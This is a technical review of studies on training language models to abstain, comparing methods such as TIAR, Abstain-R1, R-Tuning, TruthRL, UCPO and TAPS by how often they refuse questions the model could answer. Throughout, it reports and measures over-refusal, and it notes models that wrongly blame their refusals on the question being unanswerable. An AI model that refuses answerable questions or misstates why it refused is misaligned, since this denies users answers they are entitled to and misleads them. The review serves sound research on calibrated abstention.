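Pan and colleagues keep the +1, 0, −1 reward but change the advantage. After GRPO rescales the rewards, their method, TIAR, adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. In the example group with two right answers and three wrong ones, p̂ is 40%, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.16 to 0.36. They adjust the advantage because changing the reward would also alter the advantages of the right and wrong answers.

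TIAR keeps the fixed threshold of one half, although Pan and colleagues present it as a way around it. Because 1 − 2p̂ changes sign at exactly one half, TIAR pushes the model harder in the same direction as the ordinary reward on either side of the threshold. It therefore adds no incentive to answer questions that the model gets right 40% of the time.

TIAR's measured gain over TruthRL is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 656 CRAG questions for 20 steps and tested it on the 31 parts of AbstentionBench. TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of the 31, about what chance would produce, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper's averages are also inconsistent, since another table lists TruthRL's accuracy on the full benchmark as 67.07%.

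AbstentionBench uses fixed labels for which questions should be answered. Its precision score is the share of abstentions that fall on questions that shouldn't be answered. The score therefore reflects needless refusals, but it doesn't measure how often a model abstains on questions whose answers it knew.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. It earns 2 points for a right answer. Right or wrong, it also earns a confidence score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The model refuses only when it is in use, where answers with confidence below a chosen threshold are withheld.

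The points for right answers are necessary because the confidence score alone would reward a model for getting fewer answers right. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76 on the confidence score, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence averages 0.91.

In the experiments, a simple classifier read the model's confidence from its internal state, rather than the model stating it in words. Among questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got right more than nine times in ten, the share answered with confidence above the threshold rose during training from 47% to between 78% and 81%, so the method would probably still withhold about a fifth of these answers. The model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the final share answered was 98%, with an accuracy of 94%.

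## Tests that mix answerable questions with questions that have no answer

Many studies label questions as answerable or unanswerable regardless of what a particular model knows. A question counts as answerable if its text, or a document supplied with it, determines the answer. The test sets mix these questions with others that nobody could answer.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built many such questions by altering math problems. One of their pairs, lightly reworded, runs as follows:

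- Someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase?
- Someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase?

The answer to the first problem is 7, the number erased from the run 1 to 69. The second problem omits the words "beginning with 1", so it has no single answer: the runs 10 to 61, 18 to 52 and 27 to 44 also fit, with 40, 21 and 37 erased. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

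Any model is right to refuse a question that has no answer, but refusing an answerable question counts as a false abstention even if the model could never solve it.

Fixed labels count every refusal of a question that has an answer as a false abstention. On hard questions, this can give a far higher rate than a rule based on what the model knows. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to refuse some questions and answer others. Subtracting the trained model's right and wrong answers from the total gives refusal rates of 25.7% on TriviaQA and 85.2% on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Every question in both sets has an answer, so under fixed labels these are also the false-abstention rates. But the model answered only 2.7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly before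 training, so at most about 3% of its refusals there were on questions it used to get right.

For this reason, such rates can't be averaged with Yang and colleagues' 10% to 16% or Cheng and colleagues' 43%. The tests also measure whether a model can detect a fact missing from the problem, rather than one missing from its own memory.

### Different signals for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

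*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examined whether models have separate signals for the two kinds of question. Wagner gave five chat models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 questions each from SelfAware, a benchmark that includes questions with no definite answer, such as where all aliens are located. He sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer.

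He then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of measurement. Output confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. The hidden state is the set of numbers inside the network after it has read the question and before it answers. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random question from one group above a random question from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

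| Measurement | Right answers against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Output confidence is a fairly good indicator of whether an answer is right but a very poor indicator of whether the question has an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The corresponding answerability scores were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90. A system that refuses when confidence is low would therefore treat unanswerable questions much like questions the model gets wrong. A system that refuses when answerability is low would still answer the questions the model gets wrong.

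Wagner points out that much of the near-perfect score comes from wording. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and its answerable ones are not. He repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The classifiers scored 0.50 to 0.58 using output confidence, 0.69 to 0.73 using the hidden state and 0.59 using wording alone. The hidden state still carries a signal on CREPE, but a far weaker one than the SelfAware results suggest.

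*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identified internal directions that control whether a model abstains. It found that the direction for problems with the question partly overlaps with the direction for missing knowledge. The experiments covered only Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If the overlap is general, training a model to refuse unanswerable questions will also make it somewhat more likely to refuse questions that are merely hard for it.

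Models can also wrongly attribute their refusals to the question. Ling and colleagues gave three commercial models logic problems that all had answers, along with an "Unknown" option, and asked them to choose a reason each time they abstained. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models said the problem was objectively unanswerable rather than citing their own inability. Yet in 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier judged that the model's written reasoning had already reached the right answer.

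### The accuracy cost of unanswerable training problems

Song, Shi and Zhao started from about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a needed fact, make a condition vague or impossible, or delete the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 86.93% of the alterations correct. This means roughly one in eight of the problems labeled unanswerable was faulty. Some of these probably still had an answer, so training would have rewarded the model for refusing them.

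Four open models were trained with PPO, first on the original problems and then with 10% of them replaced by unanswerable ones. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

Each cell below gives two percentages, the first after training without unanswerable problems and the second after training with them. The first five rows show accuracy on tests with only answerable problems, and the unweighted average is calculated from those rows.

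| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |
| Average accuracy | 52.8 → 50.0 | 53.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 47.2 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
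| Altered problems refused | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |

Three of the models learned to refuse most of the altered problems, and their average accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points, which the researchers reasonably call modest. But on the answerable tests they report only accuracy, so the number of false refusals is unknown, and the drop in accuracy is a poor substitute for it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to refuse, so refusals can't plausibly explain the ten points it lost on AMC 2023, the largest drop in the table. That test has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to four problems, averaged over eight runs.

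The loss grows with the share of unanswerable problems because of how the reward works. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. If it has a chance p of solving an answerable problem, its average reward is (1 − u) × p for answering and u for refusing. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below u / (1 − u). That threshold is 11% when a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, 43% when three tenths are, and 100% when half are, at which point the model would do best by refusing everything.

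Real models can recognize many unanswerable questions, so they lose less accuracy than a model that could not tell them from answerable ones. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from about 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every mixture. The math model needed more unanswerable problems than the others before it learned to refuse. When 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its accuracy of about 49%. Its accuracy fell to 43% only when half were unanswerable.

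### How often Abstain-R1 refuses answerable questions

*Abstain-R1* trained on the same kind of altered problems and did count refusals of answerable questions. It first gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supervised training on 4,600 examples with written reasoning, then used GRPO on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable math problems.

On an answerable problem, the model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable problem, it received 0.3 for refusing and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had also identified what was missing. Following the required format added 1 on both kinds of problem. A model that maximized this reward would never refuse a question it recognized as answerable, even if it had only a 1% chance of being right. TruthRL's reward instead favors refusing when the chance of being right is below one half.

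Abstain-Test has about 2,900 questions on subjects including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of the answerable questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated.

| Version of the 3B model | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 32.4 | 9.4 |
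| Supervised stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 51.9 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 4.4 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 17.7 | 82.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 68.1 |

False refusals rose from 18.8% in the untrained model to 20.4% in Abstain-R1, an increase the researchers describe as modest. But comparing against the untrained model makes Abstain-R1 look better, because the untrained model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Its refusals had little to do with whether a question had an answer.

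The version trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison. Abstain-R1 refused 19.9 percentage points more of the answerable questions than that version and answered 10.3 points fewer correctly. So about half of the extra refusals replaced a right answer, and Abstain-R1 lost at least 15% of the right answers that the other version gave. But it also refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 4.4% for the other version, and gave wrong answers to 9.6 points fewer of the answerable ones.

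Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, the false refusal rate rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The false refusal rate was 22.8% with a penalty of 0.5 and 20.4% with the full penalty of 1.

The rate also varies with question difficulty. On three parts of another benchmark, Abstain-QA, the same trained model refused 2.6% of answerable questions from MMLU, 12.0% from PopQA and 38.9% from a set on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. It answered only 20.4% of the Carnatic questions correctly, so many of its refusals there probably replaced wrong answers. The untrained model refused 35.4% of the Carnatic questions, so training raised the refusal rate on them only slightly.

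The published totals show only that Abstain-R1 refused between 0% and 42% of the questions that the untrained model got right, which were 48.8% of the answerable questions. The rate is 42% if all of Abstain-R1's refusals of answerable questions fell on these, and zero if none did.

### Refusals caused by irrelevant documents

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. A document can let a model answer a question when it lacks the fact, but an unhelpful one can make it refuse a question it could have answered alone. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measures these refusals. It samples the model's answers without documents to determine which questions the model knows, so its over-refusal rate is a share of those questions, unlike the *Abstain-R1* rate.

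One study compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which adds documents to the training prompts. The form of R-Tuning it used replaces the answer to an unknown question with a refusal. One version of in-context fine-tuning used only irrelevant documents and kept the refusal target for unknown questions. Another added examples with both helpful and irrelevant documents, and trained the model to always answer those.

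The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The published scores are consistent with 300 test questions, 152 of them known, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts. In the last column, one of the ten documents contained the answer.

| Training | Known refused, no documents | Known refused, ten irrelevant documents | Unknown refused, ten irrelevant documents | All questions refused, one helpful document |
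|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 75.7% | 7.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents only | 3.9% | 27.0% | 58.1% | 23.0% |
| In-context, both kinds of example | 0% | 2.0% | 10.1% | 0% |

Without documents, the untrained model refused none of its known questions. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused more than a third of its known questions, and it refused known and unknown questions almost equally often. It also answered half of the known questions wrong, so the share it got right fell from 78% to 14%.

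Under these conditions, R-Tuning nearly doubled the rate at which the model refused questions it could answer, raising it by 32.3 points to 67.8%. Refusals of unknown questions rose only slightly more, by 38.5 points, which suggests that R-Tuning mostly made the model more likely to refuse whenever the prompt looked unhelpful. In-context fine-tuning on irrelevant documents lowered refusals of known questions and raised refusals of unknown ones.

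The researchers conclude that in-context fine-tuning reduces over-refusal, but this holds only when all the documents are irrelevant. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, making every question answerable, the model trained on irrelevant documents still refused 23.0% of questions. It answered about 64% correctly, compared with 86% for the model without this fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to ignore the documents and rely on its memory. Adding training examples with helpful documents fixed this, but the resulting model refused only 10.1% of unknown questions when no document helped.

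Checking the model's uncertainty both with and without the documents worked better than using a single fixed uncertainty threshold. This method first estimates whether the model can answer from memory, and it allows refusal only when neither memory nor the documents seem sufficient. With ten irrelevant documents, over-refusal by the model trained on irrelevant documents fell from 46.2% with the fixed threshold to 17.6% with this method.

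### Removing the instruction to refuse

All of these rates also depend on the instructions in the test prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B refused 96.5% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and 74.2% of the altered math problems after training.

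Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model refused answerable questions without the instruction. Its false-abstention rate probably fell close to zero, because a model that no longer refuses questions with no answer is unlikely to refuse many that have one. The same model could then refuse many answerable questions or almost none, depending on one sentence in the prompt. It was trained on prompts with and without the instruction, so it may have learned to refuse only when the instruction is present. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message.

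Wagner found that an instruction alone can make models with no special training refuse answerable questions. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged a question. When he told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions with false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the questions with false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart.

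Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a classifier rated most suspicious based on the model's hidden state. Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When he chose the same number of questions at random, it challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

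## Several abstention methods re-run under one protocol

The rates reported so far come from studies with different models, questions and judges, so we can't use them to tell whether one method makes a model give up more right answers than another. A study that runs several methods in one setup allows that comparison. However, the people who run such studies often have their own method to promote, and they may have tuned it more carefully than the others.

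### R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO on the same questions

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, re-implements R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO (uncertainty-aware policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method also from 2026). The researchers, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also propose a competing method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, for nine combinations of model and test. The models answered from memory, without documents.

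One language model graded replies during training and a different one, gpt-oss-20b, graded the tests, so a model couldn't raise its test scores with tricks that had fooled the training grader. On 300 replies that the researchers also labeled by hand, gpt-oss-20b agreed with them 91% of the time. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it had rejected a correct answer.

The re-run's version of R-Tuning adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to every answer, as the original's main version did. The original study used these statements only to rank answers, while the re-run counts every "I am unsure" as an abstention, although the user would still see the answer. The re-run also starts from chat models instead of base models. Its training targets for R-Tuning contain no reasoning, which may handicap the method against the reinforcement-learning methods, whose models reason before they answer.

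UCPO also sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining, but it calculates the advantage of an abstention from the other replies in the group instead of from a fixed reward. Groups without both a right and a wrong answer have no effect on the model. This excludes the groups of only wrong answers and abstentions that pushed Gao and colleagues' model into refusing everything.

The original TruthRL study published only totals, but the re-run includes enough detail to calculate TruthRL's false-abstention rate. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 model refused 27.3% of the questions after TruthRL training. The untrained model had answered 13.8% of those refused questions correctly, which is 3.8% of the whole test. It had answered 60.2% of the whole test correctly, so the trained model refused 6.2% of the questions the untrained model had answered correctly.

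The table gives each refusal rate as a percentage of the questions that the untrained model answered correctly in one reply. For R-Tuning and UCPO, only a minimum can be calculated. On the same test, R-Tuning answered 48.6% of the questions and the untrained model knew 60.2%, so R-Tuning must have refused at least 19% of the known ones. The "filter" column shows the rate for the untrained model when a separate confidence check withholds its least certain answers until it answers only as many questions as TruthRL does.

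| Model and test | Known before training (% of test) | TruthRL | Filter, same number of answers | R-Tuning, at least | UCPO, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 60 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 67 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 81 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 33 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 56 |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 37 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 53 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 51 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
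| Qwen2.5, PopQA | 20 | 34 | 33 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3, PopQA | 22 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, PopQA | 35 | 21 | 22 | 29 | 26 |

On TriviaQA, R-Tuning and UCPO refused more known questions than TruthRL on all three models, even at their minimums. Elsewhere, the minimums are mostly too low to rank the methods.

TruthRL's false-abstention rate depends more on the test than on the model. Across models, it is 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 21% to 39% on PopQA, with the same judge and definition of a known question. Each model knows a smaller share of the PopQA questions, and its rate rises as that share falls.

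UCPO is the least predictable of the three. After UCPO training, the two Qwen models refused more than half of the Natural Questions they had known the answers to. On PopQA, which they find harder, they answered 37% and 41% of the questions, and 61% and 72% of those answers were wrong. The rule about groups may explain this. When a model nearly always gets a question wrong, a group seldom contains a right answer, so training does little to teach the model to refuse.

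### A filter instead of abstention training

In the table, the filter and TruthRL refuse known questions at almost the same rate. The filter calculates semantic entropy by sampling ten more answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread. Across the nine combinations, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong, and 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals were on questions the untrained model had got wrong. For a weaker filter, which uses the probability of the words in the answer, the figure was only 59.5%. So the untrained model's answers already contain nearly all the information about its errors that TruthRL uses, but extracting it takes several samples.

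When both answered the same number of questions, TruthRL still got a smaller share wrong than the filter did (26.9% against 31.3%), because reinforcement learning had also made the model better at answering. The researchers therefore propose training the model for accuracy alone, with a two-way reward, and then adding a filter, a method they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Its best version uses a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, which takes much less computation than sampling ten answers.

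At matched numbers of answers, TAPS with this classifier had an average error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Against TruthRL, trained with three different rewards for abstaining, it won 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. That average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. The results are therefore good evidence that TAPS, without abstention training, does about as well as methods that use it, but weaker evidence that it does better.

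A filter's practical advantage is its adjustable cutoff. The researchers tried to get similar control over TruthRL by setting its reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In theory, these rewards set confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered moved by less than five points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the share rose from 38.2% at a reward of −0.5 to 45.5% at +0.5, although a higher reward for abstaining should have lowered it.

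In another test, Qwen2.5 answered almost everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Raising the reward to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in how many questions it answered, and raising it further changed little. GRPO's rescaling probably explains this, and may also explain why the search agent refused everything. Wei and colleagues got a much wider range of refusal rates with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, but their model had documents to read, so it produced right answers more often.

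### Asking a model for a particular level of confidence

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to make the model itself adjust its caution on request. They prompt Qwen3-14B to answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a requested threshold τ. The reward is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 85%, these rewards are 0.15, −0.85 and 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 85%.

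Researchers at two Mexican institutions trained four versions with reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, using three random seeds for each. Each version went through every question three times and generated eight replies each time. Training compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies in its group.

| Version | Size of comparison group | Thresholds practiced per question | Threshold used in the reward |
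|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | one, repeated | the requested one |
| B | 8 | one, repeated | the requested one |
| C | 8 | 60%, 75% and 90% | the requested one |
| D | 8 | 60%, 75% and 90% | always 75% |

Comparing A with B tests the effect of group size, comparing B with C tests the effect of varying the thresholds, and comparing C with D tests whether the reward needs to change with the requested threshold. The next table shows the results of raising the requested threshold from 60% to 95% on 200 TriviaQA questions. The last row shows the researchers' competing method, which does not change the answering model. A second copy of the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers, estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the system withholds any answer whose estimate is too low.

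| Version | Questions answered, at 60% → at 95% | Answers that were wrong, at 60% → at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same prompt | 78.0% → 75.0% | 44.2% → 43.3% |
| A | 28.0% → 24.5% | 29.8% → 26.5% |
| B | 33.3% → 28.8% | 29.5% → 28.3% |
| C | 29.8% → 24.5% | 26.8% → 24.5% |
| D | 46.3% → 43.0% | 32.4% → 31.0% |
| Separate answer selector | 45.7% → 1.3% | 16.1% → 0% |

A model that followed a request for 95% confidence would get at most about one answer in twenty wrong. The four trained versions got between a quarter and a third wrong, and they answered nearly as many questions as before. Version D responded to the request about as much as version C, even though D's reward never changed with the threshold, so the small response seems to come from the wording of the prompt and not from the reward. Terven and colleagues point out that if all eight replies to a question are answers, raising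 the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and the comparison within the group cancels the change.

None of the three differences between versions was reliable. On the main TriviaQA test of 2,000 questions, each was positive on average but changed sign across random seeds.

Terven and colleagues don't count false abstentions, but their totals give minimum rates. At the 65% and 85% thresholds used in the main test, the untrained model answered 45.3% of the questions correctly, while versions A, B and C attempted only 27.5%, 31.0% and 27.6%. They must therefore have refused at least 39%, 32% and 39% of the questions that the untrained model got right. The selector withheld at least 42% of the right answers it was given. It was still the better choice, because it attempted as many questions as version B and got 14.5% of them wrong instead of 25.7%. High rates of false abstention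 are to be expected when the prompt asks for 65% or 85% confidence.

Grading by exact match probably made things worse. One person, with help from ChatGPT, checked 150 replies for the researchers and found that 40 marked wrong by the exact-match rule were right. The same rule was used for the training reward, so it may have pushed the models toward abstaining, as rule-based grading did with TruthRL. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after the researchers corrected these labels. On Natural Questions, however, it scored below a system that refuses everything.

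### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes the Refusal Index as an alternative to d′ for distinguishing better judgment from more frequent refusal. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to miss. At 0, the probability of refusal doesn't tend to rise or fall with the probability of error.

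The two-pass test, in which the model first may refuse and must then answer whatever it refused, sorts the questions into four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, refused but right when forced, and refused and wrong when forced. The researchers find the correlation ρ between two normally distributed quantities that best reproduces the four counts, and convert it:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

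They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had a measure of their own to defend but no training method. Their five datasets are SimpleQA, PreciseWikiQA (questions generated from Wikipedia) and three sets in which the model also receives a text. The text lacks the answer in one set, contradicts itself in another, and supports a false statement in the third.

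The index's stability was tested with four prompts that urged different degrees of caution. Across five models on SimpleQA, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its average, accuracy on answered questions by 19%, and the index by only 9%. The index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, varying by 23%. More cautious prompts therefore mostly changed how often models refused, with little effect on which questions they refused.

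A model's index was easier to predict from its maker than from its size. Both Claude models had an index of 0.52 on SimpleQA, the highest of the 16 models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest at 0.12. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. The index was lower when the supplied text lacked the answer (0.32 on average for five models) or contradicted itself (0.24) than on PreciseWikiQA (0.48).

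The index is designed not to depend on how often a model refuses, so it doesn't show how many questions a model refuses despite knowing the answer. The second pass counts these questions, but the researchers use the count to calculate the correlation and don't publish it. It can be estimated by solving their formula for it, using each model's index, refusal rate and share of correct answers.

| Model on SimpleQA | Refusal Index | Questions refused | Estimated share of known questions refused |
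|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 85% | about two thirds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 6% | about 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chooses its refusals better than GPT-4.1 and still refuses far more of what it knows.

The researchers didn't compare any model before and after abstention training. Yang and colleagues' published scores allow that comparison for Llama-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA, if the model's answers before training are used in place of the second pass. The results are approximate, like the d′ values calculated from the same scores.

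| Version | Questions refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 18% | 0.41 |
| Absolute | 20% | 0.63 |
| Confidence-Verb | 23% | 0.72 |
| Multisample | 30% | 0.71 |

The index leads to the same conclusions as d′. Training improved the choice of which questions to refuse, and Multisample differs from Confidence-Verb mainly in refusing more often.

The same calculation for TruthRL on TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5, gives an index of about 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the semantic-entropy filter on the untrained model. Training can improve a model's refusals considerably more than a prompt does, but in this case it did no better than the filter.

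### Knowledge tuning before or after safety tuning

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, from September 2026, is the study in which models lost many right answers when safety tuning came before knowledge tuning. It compares both orders on three models. The researchers, at Hanyang University and Samsung Electronics, had no abstention method of their own. They wanted models with both kinds of refusal so they could study how those models work internally. They used CRaFT for knowledge and FalseReject for safety, with GPT-5 as the judge. FalseReject also teaches models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

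Each cell gives the percentage of all TriviaQA questions answered correctly, then the percentage refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 / 17.2 | 45.3 / 24.5 | 68.2 / 12.2 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 / 39.7 | 43.8 / 45.2 | 53.3 / 37.5 |
| Safety only | 48.5 / 32.3 | 39.5 / 40.0 | 45.5 / 41.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 / 30.5 | 44.8 / 43.6 | 67.5 / 23.7 |
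| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 / 49.5 | 41.1 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 44.9 |
| Both mixed together | 37.9 / 47.9 | 40.3 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 41.0 |

With knowledge tuning first, the models lost between 1% and 9% of the right answers they had given before any tuning. With safety tuning first, they lost 33% (Llama), 9% (Qwen) and 36% (Gemma). These are net losses, and the study doesn't report how many came from refusing known questions. On Natural Questions, putting safety tuning first instead of knowledge tuning cut Llama's correct answers from 24.0% to 9.0% of the test and Gemma's from 25.4% to 12.8%.

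Safety tuning alone also made every model refuse many more trivia questions, more than three times as many in Gemma's case. The researchers' analysis of the models' internal states suggests this may be because, inside each model, the change that goes with refusing a dangerous request points in much the same direction as the change that goes with refusing an unanswerable question. A classifier they trained to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 81% to 86% accuracy. Training one kind of refusal could therefore easily strengthen the other.

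That doesn't explain why the order of tuning matters so much. Safety tuning lowered the share of right answers when it came before knowledge tuning and raised it when it came after, from 53.3% to 67.5% in Gemma. FalseReject's harmless examples may have undone some of the needless refusals that CRaFT had taught, but the researchers didn't test this.
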